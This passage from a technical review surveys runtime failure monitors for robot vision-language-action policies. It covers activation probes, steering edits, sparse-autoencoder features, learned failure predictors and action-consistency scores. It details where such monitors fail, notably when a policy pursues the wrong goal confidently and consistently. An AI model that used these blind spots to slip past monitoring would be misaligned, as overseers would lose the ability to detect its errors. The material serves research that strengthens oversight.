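In PaliGemma, the vision-language backbone of π0.5, Grant and colleagues classified the goal most accurately at layer 13 (76%), but edits at layers 9 and 13 failed in a pilot. An edit at layer 2 worked. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler and added one direction to the layer 2 activations at the instruction's position. The robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 12 without an edit and 6 with a random direction of the same size.

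π0.5 generates movements with a separate network called the action expert. When Grant and colleagues replaced activations in its last two layers with activations recorded during another task, the robot's actions matched the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, even though the camera showed a different scene. In a test on a real arm, they moved the target object 10 to 15 cm after making the recording. The arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, which suggests that these activations encode a location rather than the object. If so, a monitor that used them to report a goal such as "picking up the toy" would overstate what they contain.

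A probe can still work as a monitor if the signal it reads doesn't cause the behavior, as long as the signal keeps tracking behavior when something goes wrong. Correlations learned from normal runs can break in those cases, as happened with the prohibitions. Evidence that the policy acts on a signal gives some reason to expect the correlation to hold, but the direct test is to check the probe on runs where the instruction and the behavior disagree.

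### Task progress

A monitor can also read how far the policy has progressed through its task. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, trained a linear probe on π0.5 to predict the fraction of time remaining, 1 − t/T, where t is the current step and T is the length of a successful demonstration. The labels need no human annotation. On held-out demonstrations, the probe explained 95% of the variance in this fraction.

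The same probe's output barely changed when the researchers replaced the target noun in the instruction, for instance "pear" with "apple", while keeping the images the same. The robot's behavior didn't change either. In all ten episodes with a swapped fruit name, the arm still reached for the original fruit. A monitor based on this probe would probably have reported normal progress while the robot fetched the wrong object.

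Bhardwaj and colleagues then trained a probe at a later layer to output no progress whenever the instruction named a different object. It did this as intended, but its R² on ordinary runs was only 0.33. They also tried to make the policy skip ahead in the task by increasing the progress encoded in its first-layer activations. The change no longer appeared in the read-outs at later layers, and the policy didn't skip to the later actions. They tested only one direction, one layer and one size of edit.

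A follow-up by an overlapping team, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, turns the plain read-out into a failure monitor. With μ as the mean length of successful runs, the score at step t is

predicted time remaining − (1 − t/μ).

Suppose μ is 200 steps and the robot gets stuck at step 60. If the probe is accurate, its output stays at 0.7 while the expected value keeps falling. The gap between them reaches an alarm threshold of 0.3 at step 120, 60 steps after the robot got stuck. A successful run that takes 300 steps would also trigger the alarm shortly before step 200, so the monitor can flag slow runs as failing.

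On 600 simulated rollouts, half of them failures, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.91 for whole episodes and 0.79 for individual time steps. It was trained only on successful runs and took 0.026 milliseconds per reading. The alarms came late. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor had flagged none of the failures a quarter of the way through the episode, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end.

On a real arm with six tasks and 120 rollouts, the reported AUROC for individual time steps was 0.78, although the six per-task scores average 0.72. The lowest score was 0.26, worse than chance, for pouring coffee beans. Spilled beans occupy a small part of the image and may hardly change the activations. But when the researchers trained the probe without the task it was tested on, the score for coffee beans rose to 0.84, so the per-task scores are unstable with only 20 rollouts each.

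This study also offers some evidence on how much access to a policy's activations helps. The same kind of probe on PaliGemma, a general vision-language model with no robot training, reached an AUROC of 0.88 in simulation, compared with 0.93 on π0.5's activations. Training on robot actions improved the signal, but most of it was available without that training.

### Symbolic state

In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to read a whole description of the scene from OpenVLA's activations, rather than a single quantity such as the goal or progress. They described the scene with true-or-false statements, 224 about objects, such as whether the bowl is on the plate, and 12 about the action. The action statements include whether the robot has grasped the bowl and whether it should now move toward the plate, which is close to a current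 subgoal. They trained 66 probes, one for each group of statements at the input embedding and at each of the 32 layers.

Accuracy was above 90% at most layers, but the study didn't balance the data and kept any statement that was true in between 1% and 99% of frames. A probe that always outputs "false" would be 95% accurate on a statement that is true in 5% of frames. The ten tasks also shared nearly the same layout, and the robot always moved one of two bowls to the plate. Lu and colleagues say that this made the classification easy. They used five successful episodes per task and no failed ones, so the results don't show what the probes would output when a run goes wrong.

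The format is still useful because a program that reasons with explicit symbols can check the statements for contradictions, such as a bowl reported to be both on the plate and inside the drawer. It could also compare the subgoal with a written plan, which is easier for a person to inspect than a probability over ten goals. Lu and colleagues sent the statements to one such program, DIARC, while the robot was running, but they didn't measure how many errors this would catch.

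### Features without labels

All of these probes need someone to decide beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of recurring patterns, called features, from unlabeled activations. It encodes each activation vector as a set of feature strengths, sets all but the strongest few to zero, and reconstructs the original vector from those few. Because only a few features can be active at once, many of them come to correspond to something recognizable. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan et al., 2026) used about 2,000 features per layer for π0.5's backbone, with at most 100 active at a time.

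Some features follow the phases of a task. In π0.5 trained on LIBERO, one feature activated when the gripper was above an object before a grasp, another at the grasp and again at the placement, a third while the arm carried the object, and a fourth near completion. A monitor could in principle track this sequence and detect a phase that repeats or never occurs, though nobody has tested that here.

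Such general features were rare. Swann and colleagues hand-labeled 30 features and trained a classifier to sort the rest into general ones and memorized ones, which respond mainly to a particular episode or scene. At the layer they studied most closely, 32 of 2,044 features were general. The memorized share was 99.6% in OpenVLA and 89% in a version of π0.5 trained on DROID, a larger and more varied set of real-robot data. These shares depend on the classifier, which the researchers think misses some general features.

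Swann and colleagues also strengthened individual features during simulated runs. Strengthening the pre-grasp feature made the robot hover over the object without picking it up, and strengthening the carrying feature made it skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. They tested each feature on three tasks. Many other features with equally clear meanings had weak or unpredictable effects, so a clear meaning doesn't guarantee that the policy uses the feature.

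The paper suggests a monitor that warns the operator when a policy is relying on memorized features. It would report a different kind of mode, whether the policy is replaying a demonstration or using a general skill, and it might give a warning before anything visibly fails. But at least 89% of the features are classed as memorized, so such features are probably active in most successful runs too, and the paper doesn't test whether their activity predicts failure.

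## Predicting failure and its type from internal activations

Engineers can also train a probe to detect failure directly, using the policy's activations from many successful and failed rollouts. The first such probes for VLAs output a single failure score, and a more recent one also classifies the type of failure.

### One failure score for many tasks

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) ran π0-FAST, an autoregressive VLA, on ten long simulated tasks and plotted its last-layer activations with t-SNE, which projects high-dimensional data into two dimensions while keeping similar points close together. Activations from failing runs gathered in one region, whatever the task. In one run, the robot made normal progress until it dropped a pot, and from then on its activations lay in this "failure zone".

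SAFE turns this pattern into a monitor. Each time the policy plans, SAFE takes the final-layer activations, just before the policy converts them into actions, and combines them into one vector e_t. SAFE-MLP scores each planning step separately and adds up the results:

s_t = σ(g(e_1)) + ... + σ(g(e_t)).

Here g is a network with one or two layers, and σ maps its output to between 0 and 1. SAFE-LSTM instead uses an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from step to step, to output a score between 0 and 1. Either version adds less than a millisecond per step.

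SAFE needs only one label per rollout for training, success or failure, and applies it to every step. If the robot drops the pot at step 70, the 69 competent steps before the drop are also labeled as failures. Similar steps in successful runs get the opposite label, so training pushes SAFE-LSTM's score toward the share of failures among similar steps. If half of the runs that pass through some state fail, the ideal score there is 0.5, which is a reasonable forecast of the outcome but doesn't mean that anything has gone wrong yet.

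Gu and colleagues tested three VLAs in simulation and held some tasks out of training. On these unseen tasks, SAFE-MLP had an average AUROC of 0.78 and SAFE-LSTM 0.77. The best baseline, which compared current activations with stored ones from successful and failed runs, had 0.74. On seen tasks, it was within 0.01 of both SAFE versions. Measures based on the probabilities of the action tokens reached 0.54 to 0.62 on unseen tasks. Most of SAFE's advantage over those measures therefore seems to come from using activations and examples of failure rather than from the trained network.

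Bhardwaj and colleagues retrained SAFE as a baseline for their progress probe. In simulation, it reached AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.86 for whole episodes on unseen tasks. On a real arm, where they scored individual time steps, SAFE-MLP fell to 0.60 on unseen tasks and SAFE-LSTM to 0.51, which is almost chance, while their progress probe reached 0.81. The real-robot test had 20 rollouts per task, and they trained each probe on only three tasks at a time. SAFE's original real-robot experiment used 13 tasks with 60 rollouts each, so a shortage of varied failures may explain part of the drop.

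### Finding the steps that show the failure

In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that SAFE's labels are noisy because they mark many normal actions as failure. Their method also needs only one label per rollout, but the LSTM learns which steps should get a high score.

The first part of the training loss compares the peak score of a failed run with the peak score of a successful one:

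max(0, m − peak of failed run + peak of successful run).

With a margin m of 0.5, if the failed run's score peaks at 0.7 and the successful run's at 0.4, the loss is 0.2. The loss reaches zero once the failed run's peak is at least 0.5 higher than the successful run's. Only the peak counts, so most steps of the failed run can keep a low score. The second part of the loss finds the sharpest rise in the failed run's score and treats it as the start of the failure. It then pushes the average score after that point above the average before it. The second part is nearly useless alone, because the sharpest rise means little until the first part has made failed runs peak higher than successful ones.

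Park and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failed runs detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm. On unseen tasks, Hide-and-Seek beat SAFE-MLP by 6 to 9 percentage points in three simulated settings and by 9 and 12 points on two sets of real-robot tasks, where it reached 91% and 97%. In one simulated test, a simple comparison with stored activations came within a point of Hide-and-Seek. A separate vision-language model given the video was less accurate (71% against 84%) and much slower, taking 2.3 seconds per judgment.

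Park and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the labels. When they gave every step the rollout's label and kept the other settings the same, balanced accuracy fell by 19 points for both OpenVLA and π0, the predecessor of π0.5. But SAFE-MLP also gives every step the rollout's label, and it scored only about 5 points below Hide-and-Seek, averaged over seen and unseen tasks. The ablation probably overstates the harm from uniform labels, since some of the 19-point drop may come from combining them with a loss function that doesn't suit them.

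### Predicting the type of failure

Neither method identifies the type of failure. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a probe called VLA-TuG that does. They trained versions of it for π0.5 and for GR00T-N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA.

At each planning step, VLA-TuG averages the activations of one backbone layer separately over the main camera's tokens, the wrist camera's tokens and the instruction's tokens. Each average has 2,048 numbers, so together they form a vector of 6,144. An LSTM with 256 hidden units reads these vectors in order, and three small networks, called heads, read its state. One outputs the failure score, and another outputs a probability for each of ten failure types. The third is meant to give the LSTM more meaningful features by matching its state to a text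 description of the current action. The whole probe takes 0.12 milliseconds per step on a GPU.

The ten failure types are the wrong object, the wrong destination, a failed grasp, a displaced or dropped object, a bad placement, a failure to open or close something, a failed button press, a stuck robot, a run that is merely too slow, and "other". In the first two, the robot competently pursues the wrong goal. On 218 tasks from LIBERO-X, a varied simulated benchmark, 37% of GR00T's failures involved the wrong object.

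Gemini, Google's vision-language model, labeled each rollout from video. For failed runs, a first pass gave the failure type and an approximate time, and a second pass over a slowed clip narrowed the time to one frame. If there was no clear mistake, the failure time was when a human operator would have taken over. The labeling cost less than $50. But Podolinsky and colleagues report no comparison with human labels, so the probe's accuracy is, strictly speaking, its agreement with Gemini.

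### Training on the steps before the failure

A failure is easy to recognize after it has happened, for example when a cup the robot dropped is lying on the floor. A probe trained on such steps may learn mainly what the aftermath looks like, which doesn't help it raise an alarm in time. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore label every step up to the failure as positive and leave the later steps out of training. They don't label the later steps as normal because those steps still show a failed run.

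To test this, they counted a detection only if the alarm came at or before the failure time. They plotted this early detection rate against the false-alarm rate and took the area under the curve up to a false-alarm rate of 40%, scaled so that a perfect monitor scores 100. A monitor that raised its alarm at the first step of randomly chosen runs would score 20, because its early detection rate would equal its false-alarm rate.

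The table compares four ways of labeling failed runs, using the same probe on LIBERO-X tasks that were not in its training data. A new combination joins familiar skills and objects in an unfamiliar way, and a new skill is a type of behavior, such as pushing buttons, that is absent from training.

| Steps labeled as failure | Steps left out | New tasks | New combinations | New skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
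| All steps up to the failure | Later steps | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
| Every step of the run, as in SAFE | None | 38.4 | 31.3 | 21.6 |
| Only the last 2.4 seconds before the failure | Later steps | 39.9 | 36.6 | 25.5 |
| The last 2.4 seconds and everything after | None | 31.3 | 25.0 | 17.0 |

Leaving out the aftermath helped most on the least familiar tasks. On LIBERO-10, a smaller benchmark, the differences were mostly no larger than the variation between repeated splits of the data.

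These results seem to conflict with Park and colleagues' argument. The best scheme marks all the normal-looking early steps as failures, and it beats the scheme that marks only the last 2.4 seconds. The measure may partly explain this, because it rewards only alarms up to the moment of failure, while balanced accuracy also rewards later ones. Early steps may also contain real warnings. If the policy is heading for the wrong object, its activations might show this well before the gripper arrives.

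Differences in design and tuning clearly matter as well as the choice of labels. With the labels in the second row, SAFE-LSTM scored 30.1 on new skills, while VLA-TuG scored 21.6.

### Early detection on seen and unseen tasks

The next table uses the same 0 to 100 measure to compare VLA-TuG with SAFE, which Podolinsky and colleagues trained on the same data.

| Test | VLA-TuG, seen | SAFE-LSTM, seen | VLA-TuG, unseen | SAFE-LSTM, unseen | SAFE-MLP, unseen |
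|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 75.1 | 75.5 | 47.9 | 34.9 | 39.9 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 70.5 | 74.1 | 47.4 | 51.2 | 39.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 67.9 | 64.6 | 40.2 | 40.4 | 42.3 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 67.0 | 64.7 | 47.0 | 41.2 | 46.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 67.8 | 62.5 | 39.0 | 30.1 | 23.5 |
| Real robot, GR00T | 47.6 | 44.5 | 25.8 | 25.1 | 20.2 |

On unseen tasks, all three probes are much worse at early detection. VLA-TuG's clearest advantage is on new skills, where it beats SAFE-LSTM by 30% in relative terms. On new combinations it is less than a point ahead of SAFE-MLP, and on new tasks it is slightly behind both versions of SAFE.

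On unseen real-robot tasks, VLA-TuG scored 25.8, hardly better than SAFE-LSTM's 25.1, and both are close to the 20 that random alarms score. The results varied widely over 40 splits of the data, with standard deviations of 11.6 and 18.8. When the researchers moved every failure time one second later, SAFE-LSTM scored higher than VLA-TuG, 26.8 to 26.3.

The real-robot data make early detection difficult. They contain 399 rollouts of eight tasks, and each probe was trained on seven tasks and tested on the eighth. Failed grasps made up 57% of the failures and happened after 4.7 seconds on average, which leaves little time for warning signs to appear. Still, early detection would be just as difficult in a factory or a home, and these figures give little reason to trust such a probe on a task it wasn't trained on.

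### How well the probe names the failure

Some failure types are much more common than others, so Podolinsky and colleagues used balanced accuracy here too, which averages the share of failures identified correctly within each type. They merged the rarest types, leaving seven groups on LIBERO-X and five on the real robot. Always guessing the most common type would score 14.3% on LIBERO-X and 20% on the real robot. They scored the type the probe predicted at its first alarm and excluded failures that raised no alarm.

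On LIBERO-X, VLA-TuG identified the correct type in 34% to 36% of failures on seen tasks and 20% to 26% on unseen ones. On the real robot, its accuracy was 54.3% on seen tasks but only 21.7% on unseen ones, which is 1.7 percentage points (8% in relative terms) better than always guessing the most common type. When the researchers read the type at the labeled moment of failure instead of at the first alarm, accuracy on unseen real-robot tasks fell to 12.1%, which is worse than guessing. The small gain at the first alarm could therefore easily be due to chance.

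The probe is more accurate when it can name three candidate failure types. On unseen LIBERO-X tasks, the right type was among the three in 56% to 60% of failures, compared with 39% to 43% for always naming the three most common types. On unseen real-robot tasks, the figure was 70.4%. The real gain there is about ten points, because three random guesses among five types would be right 60% of the time, well above the 32.6% scored by always naming the three most common types.

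Failure types seem harder to identify when the alarm comes early. On unseen LIBERO-X tasks, the standard probe's accuracy in identifying the type rose to 30% or 31% when the researchers used its prediction at the moment of failure. The version with SAFE's labels, which was worse at early detection, correctly identified the type of 26% to 30% of failures at its first alarm. This may be because its alarms come later, when more of the failure is visible.

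Learning the types didn't make the failure score more accurate either. In most tests, removing the two extra heads changed early detection by less than the variation between splits. An engineer would add type prediction only if the response depends on the type, for instance retrying after a failed grasp but calling a person for a wrong object.

### What else a failure probe may be reading

Successful and failed runs differ in many ways besides the failure, including how long they last, and a probe can use any of these differences. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated tasks in which most successful runs ended within 150 steps, while the limit was 300. A monitor that only counted steps would distinguish successful from failed runs quite well once they had finished. SAFE-MLP's score is a sum of positive terms, so it always grows with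 time. An alarm threshold that rises over the run can correct for this, but an AUROC computed from each run's highest score doesn't, unless the test compares runs of similar length.

Scene appearance is another possible shortcut. VLA-TuG's two policies rarely failed on the ordinary LIBERO-10 tasks, so the researchers partly blocked the camera's view in half of the episodes to obtain more failures. A probe's score could rise whenever the view is blocked. The higher score would be a fair estimate of risk, but it wouldn't show that the policy had entered a failure mode.

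Zhang and colleagues tested such explanations on 1,400 successful and failed runs. Their linear probes predicted a value that rises toward 1 as a successful run nears its end and stays at 0 throughout a failed run. The table shows R², the share of variance the probes explained, on unseen tasks.

| Input to the probe | R² on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.55 |
| OpenVLA | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 (general vision network) | 0.51 |
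| CLIP (general image-and-text network) | 0.51 |
| Random projection (no learned features) | 0.39 |
| Robot's own joint and gripper state | 0.11 |
| Fraction of the run completed | 0.03 |
| Task identity | 0.00 |

Arm position and task identity explain little of the result by themselves. Scene appearance explains far more, since two general-purpose networks with no robot training came close to the VLAs. Even the random projection reached 0.39. The low score for the fraction of the run completed doesn't rule out elapsed time as an explanation, because the halfway point has the same value whether a run lasts 100 steps or 300.

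A stricter test compared pairs of moments from the same task and the same time step. On average, ten probes on π0.5's activations gave the higher score to the moment with the higher true value in 92% of pairs, where chance is 50%. This rules out the step counter and task identity as full explanations. But at a given step, a run that is about to succeed usually looks further along than one that will fail, and the probes may only be detecting this visible progress. Zhang and colleagues didn't run the paired test on DINOv2, so the result doesn't show whether π0.5's activations contain any information that a camera image lacks.

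Such probes can also fail completely on new tasks. On RobotWin, another simulated benchmark, the probe on π0.5's vision encoder had an R² of 0.87 for held-out runs of familiar tasks and −0.85 for unseen tasks. A negative R² means that always predicting the average would have been more accurate.

The most worrying result for goal errors came from swapping the instruction while keeping the image fixed. A probe that measured progress toward the instructed goal should usually score the original instruction higher, but three probes on π0.5's language-conditioned layers did so in only 54%, 45% and 37% of pairs. The best π0.5 features in the table came from its vision encoder, which doesn't receive the instruction. A failure probe built on features like these could therefore miss a wrong goal, as the progress probe probably would.

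Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAct*, trained a probe to read object positions from layer 8 of OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned variant of OpenVLA, and it explained 97% of the variance. In 300 simulated episodes with rearranged objects, they compared the probe's error with the distance between the target and the place where the gripper first closed. In successful runs, the probe was off by 3.4 cm and the gripper by 7.8 cm. In failed runs, the probe was off by 10.4 cm and the gripper by 34.9 cm, so the activations still encoded the object's rough position even though the gripper closed far from it. Because the activations encode object positions, a failure probe trained on them could learn which positions often lead to failure without detecting any mistake by the policy.

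*ProbeAct* uses simple, explicit geometric rules to compare the object positions from the probe with the gripper's movement. The monitor reports an empty grasp if the gripper closes completely, or if it rises while the object stays on the table. It reports a drop if the gripper snaps shut while carrying something. These rules identify a few types of physical failure without training on failed runs, and a person can check why an alarm went off. However, they detect a failure only after it has happened, and the paper reports the effect on task success but no detection or false-alarm rates.

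## Monitoring the actions the policy proposes

A monitor can also use only the action chunks that the policy outputs. This works with closed models, whose activations are unavailable, and the monitor checks the same commands that move the robot. Two chunks planned at different times may contain different actions for the same future moment, which suggests that the plan is unstable. A batch of chunks sampled from one observation shows how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible movements.

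### Three ways to score the chunks

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built a monitor called Sentinel for diffusion policies. Its fast component, STAC, uses the h − k time steps that two successive chunks share. At each planning step, STAC samples a whole batch of chunks and keeps only the overlapping part of each. It then measures a statistical distance D between the old batch and the new one, and adds up these distances from the start of the run:

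η_t = D_1 + D_2 + ... + D_j,

where D_i compares the batch from planning step i with the next batch. STAC raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold set from successful runs. The idea is that a chunk contains an implicit forecast. If the scene develops much as it did in training, the new plans should roughly repeat the rest of the old ones. A small batch describes a distribution with several modes poorly, so Agia and colleagues sampled 256 chunks per step on tasks with many modes and 32 on the others.

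Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, look at one planning step at a time. Their action-chunk entropy, or ACE, also samples a batch of B chunks, but from a single observation. For each future time step, it sorts the B proposed actions into bins and computes the entropy −Σ p_b log p_b, where p_b is the share of actions in bin b. The score is the sum over the chunk:

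ACE_t = E_t + E_(t+1) + ... + E_(t+h−1).

Estimating entropy separately at each time step keeps the batch small, because estimating it over whole chunks would take far more samples. The monitor adds up the scores from a sliding window of recent planning steps. The full method, FIPER, raises an alarm only if the score for unfamiliar observations is also high.

ActProbe, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, describe, needs no extra samples. It computes two numbers from the chunks that the policy outputs anyway. The temporal consistency error is the mean squared difference between the overlapping parts of the last two chunks. With d numbers per action, it is

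TCE_t = Σ ‖a_old − a_new‖² / ((h − k)d),

where the sum runs over the h − k shared time steps. The action chunk magnitude, ACM_t = ‖a_t‖, is the length of the current chunk written as one long vector. Large values may indicate the oversized corrections that often precede a failure. OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, so its chunks don't overlap, and TCE becomes the squared difference between consecutive actions.

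A small LSTM with about 24,000 parameters, including its output layers, computes a failure probability from these two numbers, the fraction of the time limit that has passed, and an encoding of the instruction. Unlike STAC and ACE, ActProbe needs failed runs for training. Like SAFE, it labels every step of a failed run as a failure.

### One choice between two directions

The Wasserstein distance measures how far the distribution of actions changes between two plans. It is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose an action is a single number, and the policy can move to −1 or to +1. If the policy starts with a 50/50 mix and commits to +1, half of the probability moves by 2, so the distance is 1. If it flips from −1 to +1, all of the probability moves by 2, so the distance is 2.

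The table also includes a policy that spreads its actions evenly over eight bins between −1 and +1. Entropy and variance describe the current plan, and the last column compares the two chunks the policy outputs.

| Behavior | Wasserstein distance | Entropy (nats) | Variance | Squared difference between chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Commits from 50/50 to +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 4 |
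| Flips from −1 to +1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Stays at 50/50 | 0 | 0.69 | 1 | 0 or 4 |
| Stays spread over eight bins | 0 | 2.08 | 0.33 | 0 to 3.1 |

Entropy ranks these two policies correctly, but variance does not. The policy with two sharp options may be working perfectly well, yet it has three times the variance of the policy with no clear option. Agia and colleagues found this problem on Push-T, where output variance was a poor failure detector because successful runs also had high variance.

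The second row illustrates Römer and colleagues' objection to STAC. A policy that picks one of two open routes around an obstacle is behaving correctly, but its action distribution changes sharply when it does so. Two such choices add as much to the score, measured by Wasserstein distance, as one flip from the left route to the right.

STAC's usual distance is less severe on commitments. Maximum mean discrepancy, one of the versions Agia and colleagues tested, compares how similar the samples are within each batch and between the two batches. If κ is the similarity it assigns to −1 and +1, a commitment scores (1 − κ)/2 and a flip scores 2(1 − κ), so a commitment counts a quarter as much as a flip. Calibration also helps, because the successful runs used to set the threshold contain commitments too. But a threshold high enough to allow for them can also miss a real flip.

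STAC and ACE each miss a different kind of switch. If the policy stays at 50/50 between two directions and draws a new one at every planning step, the robot may switch back and forth while STAC's distance stays at zero, because the distribution never changes. ACE gives zero to a clean flip, because the policy is certain both before and after it. Comparing the output chunks directly, as ActProbe does, catches both cases, but it also reacts when the policy harmlessly commits to one direction and the earlier chunk happened to go the other way.

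### Comparing STAC and entropy on real policies

Römer and colleagues compared STAC and ACE on five tasks. In the table, detection time is the average time of the first alarm, as a fraction of the maximum run length, across the failures the monitor caught.

| Task | Balanced accuracy, STAC | Balanced accuracy, ACE | Detection time, STAC | Detection time, ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
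| Stacking blocks | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Push-T | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

ACE was faster on every task and more accurate on three. Römer and colleagues say these three involve especially varied actions, which fits their objection.

The Push-T runs came from the Sentinel study, where STAC's balanced accuracy was above 90%, compared with 71% here. One likely reason is that Agia and colleagues summed the distances over the whole run, while Römer and colleagues used a sliding window of recent steps. In a separate test, Römer and colleagues found that summing over the whole run can raise accuracy but delays the alarm, and they concluded that it detects failures mainly because failed runs last longer. Suppose every planning step adds 1 to the score and successful runs end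 after about 10 steps. A threshold of 12 will then flag any run that reaches step 13, however steady its plans are. Some of STAC's original accuracy may therefore come from measuring how long runs last.

A third comparison complicates the earlier findings. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) tested two VLAs, π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA, on six real-robot tasks and on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with added disturbances. It also introduced ACC, a detector that resembles TCE but divides the disagreement by the robot's speed and smooths it heavily over time. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall is the detection rate. This area depends on how often the policy fails, so the numbers are comparable within a row but not between rows. The real-robot figures are averages over the six tasks.

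| Policy and test | STAC | ACE | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, real robot | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| π0.5, real robot | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| X-VLA, LIBERO-Plus | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

For X-VLA, STAC was almost perfect in simulation but the worst of the three on the real robot. For π0.5, STAC beat ACE only on the real robot. The objection about commitments doesn't explain this pattern. STAC should have struggled on the real cup task, whose demonstrations had several modes, but it reached 0.98 there with X-VLA, its best real-robot result, and beat ACE by 0.61 to 0.41 with π0.5. A harmless commitment can raise STAC's score, but these results suggest that other differences between policies and tasks often matter more.

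ACC did well in all four tests using only one chunk per planning step. Sampling 32 chunks for STAC and ACE was too slow to run live, so Seligmann and colleagues computed those scores from recorded runs. In ActProbe's ablations, Huang and colleagues also found that the plain squared difference between output chunks predicted failure at least as well as the same difference computed from resampled chunks, when a small network took it as input. An engineer who wants to monitor actions could reasonably start with a signal that doesn't require resampling, since it takes less computation.

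### Confident and consistent mistakes

If the operator asked for +1 and the policy moves steadily to −1, its successive plans are consistent, its entropy is zero and its movements are a normal size, so none of the three scores is expected to rise. The same is true if the policy stops and keeps proposing to stay where it is.

Agia and colleagues measured this weakness in two simulated tasks, covering an object and closing a box, under conditions where most failures were consistent. STAC detected 44% of the failures, compared with 99% of erratic failures in the box task.

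The problem matters especially for VLAs, which can fall back on a familiar task when given an unfamiliar instruction. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports that when instructions in one set of tasks were altered, the policy carried out other tasks from its demonstrations. In another test, the policy chose the wrong object and kept tracking it after the object moved. Its control was working well, so its action chunks would probably have looked much like those of a successful run. This is probably also why entropy failed to flag most of OpenVLA's forbidden executions, described earlier.

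### Asking a video judge

Sentinel addresses this by running a vision-language model as a second monitor alongside STAC. The model receives the camera images so far as a video, along with a task description, the elapsed time and the time limit. It is prompted to write questions about how the robot and the objects move, answer them, assess whether the robot can still finish in time, and end with "ok" or "failure". The elapsed time helps the model distinguish a slow robot from a stuck one.

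GPT-4o needs the video to distinguish successful runs from failures. Given only a single image, it reported a failure in every run of the box task, including the successful ones. With video, it passed 91% of the successful runs and detected 77% of the erratic failures. On the consistent failures that STAC often missed, using both monitors raised the detection rate from 44% to 93%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

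Agia and colleagues also tested both monitors on a real robot pushing a chair, with ten failed and ten successful runs. STAC detected eight failures with one false alarm, and the video judge detected nine with none. Together they detected all ten, with one false alarm. The results are encouraging, but with only ten runs of each kind, the true detection and false alarm rates could be quite different.

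The judge, GPT-4o, took 14.0 seconds on average to respond in 2024, and Agia and colleagues queried it only twice per run. The average detection time they report for the chair task, 12.9 seconds, is shorter than the average response time, so it probably excludes the wait for an answer. They argue that the delay is acceptable because a lack of progress rarely needs an urgent response. This is reasonable for a stalled robot, but less so for one that is carrying off the wrong object. In the LIBERO-X runs of Podolinsky and colleagues, wrong-object failures happened after 5.8 seconds on average.

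Newer judges are faster, though there is little evidence that they are accurate. The vision-language model in Park and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, needed 2.3 seconds per judgment and was less accurate than their activation probe. GR00T plans every 0.4 seconds in the LIBERO-X runs, and at that pace the robot would start five or six new chunks before the judgment arrived. A 2.3-second delay may be short enough to stop a robot heading for the wrong shelf, but not to prevent a collision. The tasks and models differ from Sentinel's, so the comparison doesn't show whether judges have become more accurate since 2024.

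### ActProbe's results and a much less favorable re-test

Huang and colleagues mainly tested how well ActProbe distinguishes failed from successful runs using only the first quarter of each run. The table shows AUROC on tasks absent from training. STAC-Single is a version of STAC that compares single chunks instead of batches.

| Policy and benchmark | ActProbe | STAC-Single | SAFE-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
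| π0, LIBERO | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.74 | not applicable | 0.68 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

ActProbe averaged 0.74, compared with 0.65 for SAFE-MLP. On tasks seen in training, the gap was smaller and SAFE-MLP sometimes scored higher, for instance 0.81 against 0.76 with OpenVLA. Huang and colleagues suggest that activations mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behavior, so a probe on them can overfit to familiar tasks.

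ActProbe also depends on the task instruction. When the researchers replaced the instruction encoding with one from an unrelated type of task, AUROC for tasks that involve opening something fell from 0.83 to 0.49, about chance. With no instruction, it was 0.71. The detector has evidently learned what normal chunks look like for each type of task, so the wrong instruction can make it useless.

The real-robot result is weak. On a humanoid robot, a version of ActProbe trained only in simulation was right in 6 of 12 trials on one task and 5 of 12 on another. On any 12 trials, either a monitor that always raises an alarm or one that never does will be right at least six times. Huang and colleagues present the result as successful transfer because ActProbe beat STAC-Single, which was right in 0 and 1 trials on the two tasks, and SAFE-MLP, which was right in 2 and 3.

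Podolinsky and colleagues then compared ActProbe and STAC with their own probe, VLA-TuG. They used the early-detection measure described above, which ignores alarms after the labeled moment of failure and gives random alarms at the first step a score of 20.

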